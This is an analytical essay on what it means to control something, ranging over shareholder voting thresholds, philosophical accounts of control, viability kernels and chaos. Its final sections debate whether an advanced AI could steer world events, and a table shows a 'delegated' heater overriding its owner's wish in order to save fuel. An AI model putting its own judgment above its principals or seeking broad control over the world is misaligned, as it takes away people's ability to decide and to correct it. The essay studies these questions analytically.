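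Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where controlling shareholders owe special duties to the company and its other shareholders. In litigation over Elon Musk's pay, the court treated him as a controlling shareholder of Tesla even though he had only 22 per cent of the votes. Lawmakers then decided that stock ownership alone cannot make someone a controlling shareholder if they hold less than a third of the voting stock. *Shareholder Voting Power* (2026), by the law professor Jonathon Zytnick on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, compares this rule with a measure of voting power like Leech's. In nearly a third of American companies whose largest shareholder has between 25 and 30 per cent, that shareholder can decide the result in more than 99 per cent of possible coalitions. Some shareholders with only about 20 per cent have the same power.

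The size of the largest stake explains only about half of the differences in voting power between companies. Together with the concentration of the other large stakes, it explains 84 per cent. Turnout matters too, because private investors vote less often than institutions. If Musk votes all of a 22 per cent stake and the owners of 60 per cent of the other shares vote, he casts 32 per cent of the votes.

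These figures are good evidence that a third of the stock is a poor measure of voting power, but, as CLS Blue Sky Blog acknowledges, they do not show that Delaware should abandon the rule. A court that looked at the whole pattern of ownership might classify more shareholders correctly, but investors would find its decisions harder to predict, and the pattern can change whenever another shareholder sells. Voting power is also only part of control, which can come from contracts or relationships with managers.

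A fixed threshold also gives people near it a reason to adjust their behaviour. An investor who wants influence without the duties can stop buying at 33 per cent, and one who wants to avoid reporting a share of another company's losses may prefer 19 per cent to 21. A presumption such as the one in IAS 28 limits this, because an investor with 19 per cent may still have significant influence if other evidence clearly shows it. But it also loses some of the certainty of a fixed number. The broad wording of "decisive influence" makes avoidance harder still, and the outcome less certain, because staying below a set shareholding is not enough to escape it.

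### When the stakes set the threshold

Whether a threshold is natural or conventional therefore depends on the case. One test is how much more influence it takes to go from fairly reliable to very reliable control. For measles, raising the chance of preventing a large outbreak from 90 to 99 per cent requires about 0.3 percentage points more immunity. In the company with very small shareholders, raising the chance of winning from 90 to 99 per cent requires a stake nearly 80 per cent larger. The spread of an infection has a tipping point, so the choice of reliability level barely changes the threshold. A majority rule can have the same effect when there are only a few voters. Where there is no tipping point, the threshold depends on the reliability level someone chooses.

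That doesn't make the choice arbitrary, because it can depend on what failure would cost. Suppose an investor could make sure of winning a vote by paying another shareholder for a voting agreement. If the agreement costs C and losing the vote would cost L, it is worth buying when the chance of losing is greater than C/L. The investor should therefore rely on its own stake only if the chance of winning is at least

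1 - C/L

If an agreement costs £1 million and the potential loss is £10 million, a 90 per cent chance of winning is enough, and an investor with 5 per cent of the dispersed company can rely on that stake alone. If the potential loss is £100 million, the investor needs a 99 per cent chance, and therefore either the agreement or a larger stake. The formula applies to an investor who cares only about average gains and losses. An investor who would be ruined by a single defeat has reason to demand a higher chance.

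Different stakes can also justify different definitions of control. The European Commission notes that "control" may have other meanings in laws on taxation, air transport or the media. A mistake about control may lead to an unnecessary notification under merger law, or let a foreign owner run an airline that the law reserves for domestic owners. A lawmaker who worries more about the second mistake can reasonably set a lower threshold for control in aviation, even though the shareholders and their votes are the same.

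The stakes matter even where there is a natural turning point, because officials have to decide how far beyond it to go. Suppose travellers bring 20 cases of measles a year into a country where R₀ is 15. There will be about 200 cases in all if 94 per cent of people are immune, 80 if 95 per cent are, and 36 if 97 per cent are. If the assumptions behind the formula are right, no large outbreak can take hold at any of these levels. Whether to pay for the extra immunity therefore depends on how much it costs and how bad the remaining cases are.

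## How the preferred region is chosen and when it can be held

People who agree on how reliable control must be can still disagree about the preferred region. If a cabin's owner wants 18 to 22 °C and a guest wants 24 to 26 °C, the same heater may keep the temperature in the owner's range every day without ever bringing it into the guest's.

### Whose preference counts

Like Dennett's later *Elbow Room*, *Essays in philosophical analysis* (Rescher, 1969) ties control to what somebody wants. Positive control is the power to assure a desired result, and negative control is the power to prevent an undesired one. *The Mechanistic and Normative Structure of Agency* (Winning, 2019) discusses Rescher's example of a reservoir that empties through a pipe with two valves, each operated by a different person. Either person can stop the flow, so each has full negative control. Water flows only when both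 valves are open, so neither can assure a flow alone.

The same valve therefore gives its operator more control if they want the pipe dry than if they want it running. Suppose the other operator opens the second valve on 95 per cent of days. On those days, the first operator can get water by opening their own valve, and would get none if they left it shut. If the required reliability is 90 per cent, this counts as control under the threshold definition. Rescher would call it partial control, because the other operator can always stop the flow.

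Rescher uses "influence" for the ability to make something more or less likely. Vitamin pills may lower a person's chance of catching a cold, but they do not give them even partial control over it. A casino controls a roulette wheel if it can choose where the ball lands, and merely influences the wheel if it can only shift the odds. Suppose a casino can make the ball land on red 95 times in 100, compared with 18 in 37 on a fair wheel. This is influence by Rescher's definition, but under the threshold definition, with a required reliability of 90 per cent, the casino controls the colour, though not the number.

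Rescher also imagines a navigator, the only survivor on a wartime aircraft, who is trying out the controls to learn what they do. The navigator's settings determine every movement of the aircraft, so in Rescher's terms the navigator "is in control of" it, but does not "have control over" it until the settings serve a purpose. Under the threshold definition, the navigator has no control yet, just as a thief who doesn't know the combination does not control a lock.

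Winning thinks Rescher's talk of desire is too anthropomorphic. Biologists describe control by cells, single molecules and parts of the nervous system that work below the level of conscious goals, and none of these has desires in any ordinary sense. Winning instead defines control as influencing the right aspects of something, in the right ways and at the right times. What counts as "right" can depend on an outside observer's perspective or on the system's own.

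On this account, a system has its own perspective if it sorts its inputs into fixed categories, answers each category with a fixed response, and ignores all other detail. For the system to be a controller, its responses must also be different settings of one thing, which engineers call the control parameter. A light switch meets these conditions. However someone presses it, the switch ends up either on or off, and each position goes with one state of the light. An analogue thermostat may not meet them, since it need not divide temperatures into categories. In that case, Winning would say that the person who installed it does the controlling. Likewise, the sun keeps the planets in regular orbits but does not control them.

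Winning's minimal standard oddly counts a light switch as a controller in its own right, but not a thermostat that holds a room at 20 °C. It also covers only which response goes with which input. Winning treats whether the result is good enough as a separate matter of effectiveness. In Winning's sense, someone who drives home from a pub after several drinks has the same degree of control over the car as before, but exercises it less effectively. Under the threshold definition, the driver has lost control if drinking cuts the chance of staying in the lane below the required level.

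Winning's talk of perspectives is still useful, because a claim of control is incomplete until we specify whose region we mean. A biologist can define the region by what an organism needs to survive, without supposing that its cells want anything. In the cabin example, we can say that the heater gives the owner control by the owner's standard but not by the guest's, without deciding who is right about the temperature.

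Sometimes several people's preferences count at once. In *Collective management of environmental commons with multiple usages* (2021), Alvarez, Zaleski and colleagues consider a lake next to a farm. The lake's users identify which variables matter to them and which states they find desirable. A region that suits everyone is the overlap of their separate regions, so it is usually narrower and harder to hold. If the room's owner accepts 18 to 22 °C and a guest accepts 21 to 25, they agree only on 21 to 22. The heater must then be able to vary its effect by 19 °C instead of 16. If the guest insists on at least 24, the regions do not overlap, and no heater can satisfy both in the same room.

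### Four readings of one request

When a person acts through a system that interprets requests, the preferred region also depends on how the system interprets them. Brcic and Yampolskiy list four types of control, taken from Yampolskiy's earlier work, that differ in how an agent treats a person's desires. Suppose a cabin's owner comes in from the rain on a 10 °C day and tells an automated 5.6 kW heating system, "Make it as warm as you can."

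| Type of control | How the system treats the request | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | It takes the words literally and runs at full power | 38 °C |
| Implicit | It adds common sense and stops short of a dangerous heat | 30 °C |
| Aligned | It infers that the owner is chilled and wants to be comfortable | 24 °C |
| Delegated | It decides for itself what is best for the owner in the long run, and saves fuel for January | 19 °C |

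The system is strong enough to produce any of these temperatures, but if the owner would be happy anywhere from 22 to 25 °C, only the aligned reading gives them what they want. The explicit reading would be right for an owner who was preparing a sauna.

Delegated control is the hardest case for the threshold definition. The system reliably keeps the temperature within a region for the owner's benefit, but it chose that region itself. One test is whether the region would change if the owner's preference changed. Under delegated control, an owner who prefers 24 °C and one who prefers 19 °C might both get 19 °C. Chin and colleagues require a controller to set the goal, and in that case neither owner does. An owner who can overrule the system still has the ability to control the temperature, much as the driving instructor can control the learner's car.

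Winning's later paper on mechanistic explanation distinguishes closed-ended controllers, which have a fixed relation between input and output, from open-ended ones, which select a response because it is appropriate. A simple device can carry out a literal request in a closed-ended way, so its owner can work out from the settings which region it will hold. Delegated control, as Brcic and Yampolskiy describe it, is open-ended, and the owner has to rely on the system's judgement of what is appropriate.

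Getting what one desires may also be unsafe. Brcic and Yampolskiy warn that control is not sufficient for safety, because people often make unsafe choices. Yet they define the safety of a system A as staying within A's desired subset of states. The warning and the definition are consistent only if "desired" means something like what is good for A in the definition of safety, and what A actually wants in the definition of control.

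### How wide the region may be

The outside temperature again ranges from -10 to +10 °C. As the preferred region widens, the power needed to keep the cabin in it falls, and eventually reaches zero.

| Preferred region | Adjustable heater needed for every day | Days in the region without heating |
|---|---|---|
| 18 to 22 °C | 5.6 kW | 0% |
| 10 to 30 °C | 4 kW | 0% |
| 0 to 40 °C | 2 kW | 50% |
| -10 to 50 °C | none | 100% |

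The baseline clause rules out control over the widest region, because the unheated cabin never leaves it, but it allows control over a region only slightly narrower. If the lower limit is -9 °C, the unheated cabin stays in the region on 95 per cent of days. An owner who requires 99 per cent can then get control with a 0.2 kW heater, which adds a single degree. It is true that this owner "controls the temperature", but someone who hears only that will imagine far more than one degree of heating.

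Choosing the preferred region after the event is a more serious problem. Suppose a heater stuck at 5.6 kW brings the cabin to 31 °C, and the owner then announces that 29 to 33 °C was the aim all along. An unheated cabin would never be that warm, so comparison with the baseline does not reveal that the range was chosen afterwards. But the owner could have made a similar announcement about a range around 20 °C or 37 °C if the cabin had reached that temperature instead. The claim of control is empty because no temperature would have counted as a failure.

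People can do the same thing less blatantly by setting many targets and remembering only those that are met. Suppose a government sets 20 targets for the year, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of being met if the government does nothing. The chance that at least one is met without any action is 1 - 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent, so a government that reports only its successes will usually have one to report.

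Fixing the region before the period begins and comparing the result with the baseline together prevent these abuses. Both are needed because someone who fixes the region beforehand could still choose -10 to 50 °C, and the baseline alone would not prevent redrawing the region around whatever temperatures the heater produced.

Neither precaution prevents people from changing the preferred region later. A health ministry may raise its acceptable level of disease for next year, but not for the year that has just ended. The region can also change on a schedule, such as 20 to 22 °C by day and 14 to 16 °C at night, as long as the schedule is set in advance.

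An observer who infers someone's preferences from their behaviour has to take similar care. If we watch a cabin for a month, find that it stayed between 12 and 17 °C, and conclude that the owner prefers that range, the owner will count as successful whatever the temperature had done. It is better to infer the region from one month and check whether the temperature stays within it during the next, preferably in different weather.

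### When a situation can be held in its region

A situation can be inside the preferred region at a moment when nobody can keep it there. The mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin developed viability theory, which deals with this problem. Aubin et al. (2011), in *Viability Theory*, study the starting states from which a system can remain in a given set forever. These states make up the *viability kernel* of the set. Monnet, Ninin and Jaulin, in *Viability Kernel Approximation*, define it as

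Viab(K) = {x ∈ K | ∃u, ∀t ≥ 0, φ(t, x, u) ∈ K}

A state x belongs to the kernel of the region K if, starting from x, at least one way of steering u keeps the system in K at every later time. φ(t, x, u) is the state that the system reaches at time t if it starts at x and is steered by u.

Consider a car heading straight for a wall at 20 metres a second, with no room to swerve. The preferred region is every state in which the car has not reached the wall. The brakes can slow it by at most 5 metres a second each second. A car with speed v and braking a needs a distance of

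v²/2a

to stop, which here is 400/10 = 40 metres. At 30 metres from the wall, the car is still in the preferred region, but no policy will keep it there. If the driver brakes as hard as possible, the car reaches the wall two seconds later at 10 metres a second. The driver lost control on passing the 40-metre mark, before the car left the region.

Whether a car is in the kernel depends on its whole state, which includes its speed as well as its distance from the wall. A second car, also 30 metres from the wall but travelling at 15 metres a second, needs only 22.5 metres to stop, so its driver still has control. A car needs 10 metres to stop from 10 metres a second, and 90 metres from 30 metres a second.

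In the simple cabin examples, the heater took effect immediately, so an owner with a powerful enough heater could hold any temperature in the region. Momentum, delay and limited supplies make the kernel smaller than the region, so control can be lost while the situation is still in the region. For example, a cabin with an empty wood box may still be at 20 °C at dusk, but nothing can keep it warm until morning.

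Alvarez and colleagues find the same pattern in their lake. In some states the lake and the farm are both in acceptable condition, but even the most severe measures cannot keep them both that way. Either the lake becomes eutrophic (so rich in nutrients that algae take over) or the farming becomes unsustainable. Someone who measured only the present condition of the lake and the farm would notice the problem too late.

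Well inside the kernel, by contrast, the controller can do almost anything for the moment. A driver who is 200 metres from the wall at 20 metres a second may brake, coast or speed up a little. At 40 metres, only full braking will stop the car in time. A controller therefore has to recognise the edge of the kernel and act correctly there, but doesn't have to act continuously. Recognising the edge can be difficult because computing a kernel is not easy in general, as *Comparison Theorem for Viability Kernels via Conic Preorders* (2020) notes.

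From some states, the situation stays in the preferred region without any action. *From lakes and glades to viability algorithms* (2017) calls a set of such states a "shelter" and compares it to a nest where ducklings can stay forever without having to swim. A car parked on level ground 30 metres from the wall is in a shelter, so by the baseline clause nobody controls whether it stays there. Control is possible in states that are in the kernel but not in a shelter, such as when a car is moving 60 metres from the wall.

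The kernel covers an unlimited future, whereas a claim of control usually concerns a stated period. If that period is short enough, a situation can appear to be under control when control has already been lost. *The method of characteristics revisited. A viability approach* uses the phrase "life expectation" for how long a path can stay inside a set. At 30 metres from the wall, the fast car has a life expectation of two seconds under full braking, but would last only 1.5 seconds if the driver did nothing. Over a period of 1.8 seconds, the driver therefore satisfies every clause of the threshold definition. To avoid misleading claims of control, the period should be long enough to include the consequences of the present state.

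Control ends even earlier under uncertainty. Suppose the road surface is unfamiliar, and the greatest possible braking is equally likely to be anything from 4 to 6 metres per second per second. A driver who brakes at 40 metres has an even chance of stopping in time. The driver must brake by 47.6 metres for a 90 per cent chance and by 50 metres to be certain. Two experts who disagree about the road could both accept braking at 50 metres. This distance corresponds to what *Robust Viability Analysis of a Controlled Epidemiological Model* (2017) calls a robust viability kernel, which contains only the states from which a single strategy satisfies the constraints in every scenario considered. Alvarez and colleagues similarly look for states from which people can maintain the lake under several conflicting models of how it will change.

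A situation that leaves the preferred region can sometimes return to it. The cabin with the empty wood box will be too cold tonight, but a delivery of wood tomorrow can restore both the temperature and the owner's control of it. The car that hits the wall may never run again, which would be a catastrophic outcome in Brcic and Yampolskiy's sense. In both cases control is lost before the situation leaves the region, but this warning matters much more to the driver because the damage may be permanent.

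### Whether control needs prediction

The driver only has to predict roughly how well the brakes will work. Prediction is much harder in chaotic systems, where small differences grow so quickly that long forecasts fail. This has led to a dispute about whether an advanced AI could control world events or only nudge them.

Sceptics compare such an AI to the "psychohistorian" in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* stories, who uses mathematics to steer a civilisation for centuries with a few well-placed interventions. They argue that the real world is far less predictable than Asimov's galaxy. The AI's surroundings would affect the machinery it used to act on them, and its models would often be badly wrong. Small interventions would not keep a civilisation on course, and forceful ones would have even larger unintended effects.

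Their opponents reply that chaos has bounds. Nobody can forecast next month's weather in New York, but we can safely say that hundreds of tornadoes will not strike the city at once. Engineers can construct buildings that survive almost any weather without knowing the weather on a given day. An AI might likewise keep the world within a coarse region without being able to predict its exact state.

The mathematics supports this reply up to a point. The Lorenz system is a set of three equations that became a standard example of chaos. Its paths soon separate from their neighbours, but they all settle near a bounded shape called the Lorenz attractor. Aubin et al. show that a viability kernel for the system run backwards in time contains this attractor. Computing a robust viability kernel likewise requires knowing which disturbances are possible, such as how strong the wind can get, but not which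 of them will happen or when.

Control does not always need a full model of the controlled system. Under the good regulator theorem, the simplest optimal regulator must mirror the system it regulates, but Brcic and Yampolskiy point out that a sufficiently good regulator need not be optimal.

Small corrections can also hold a chaotic system if they come often enough. Suppose a deviation doubles every day, and the preferred region extends 10 units to each side of the wanted state. A deviation of 1 grows to 8 in three days and to 16, which is outside the region, in four. A controller that can push by 7 units can wait three days and then bring the deviation back to 1. One that can push by only 3 must act every two days, and one that can push by only 1 must act daily. As Principia Cybernetica Web explains, feedback removes a deviation before it can grow, so the action never has to be large. Forecasting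 the system a month ahead would be impractical, because an initial error of a millionth of a unit would grow to more than a thousand units in 30 days.

The controller must still observe the system. Brcic and Yampolskiy cite a result that a controller can reduce uncertainty about a system by no more than the amount of information it has observed. A deviation that doubles daily adds one bit of uncertainty a day, so the controller has to gather at least one bit a day to keep up.

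The sceptics' best point concerns the effects of the corrections themselves. Suppose each correction aims to remove the whole deviation but may miss by a fraction f of it, and the deviation grows by a factor g before the next correction. The worst case shrinks only if

g × f < 1

If the deviation doubles daily and the controller corrects it once a day, the controller can tolerate misses of up to half the deviation. If it corrects twice a day, g falls to about 1.4 and it can tolerate misses of up to about 70 per cent. If forceful pushes miss by a larger fraction than gentle ones, as the sceptics suspect, frequent small corrections are better than occasional large ones. But if every intervention misses by more than the deviation it was meant to remove, f is greater than 1 and correcting more often will not help.

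The dispute therefore depends partly on things that can be measured, such as how quickly deviations grow, how quickly the AI can notice and correct them, and how far its corrections miss. It also depends on whether the bounds stay fixed. The limits on New York's weather come from physics and a long record. But as the sceptics stress, a new technology that changes the economy, or changes what the AI itself learns and values, may have effects outside any range seen before, and a long record of ordinary weather does not show otherwise.

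Whether a situation can be kept in the preferred region also depends on how wide the region is. An AI might reliably keep its own power supply running, which is possible under many different conditions elsewhere, but be unable to maintain the narrower range of conditions that people need to live well. The sceptics and their opponents could therefore both be right, since the sceptics worry mainly about goals compatible with human life, while their opponents argue that broad control is possible.

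Smaller trials would provide some evidence. Before each new intervention, the AI would state the range within which it expected to keep the outcome, and observers would count how often the outcome fell outside that range. A low count would be weak evidence if the interventions were familiar, but it would support the view that the AI could do more than nudge the outcome if they were unlike any it had tried before and the ranges were narrow enough to matter to people.
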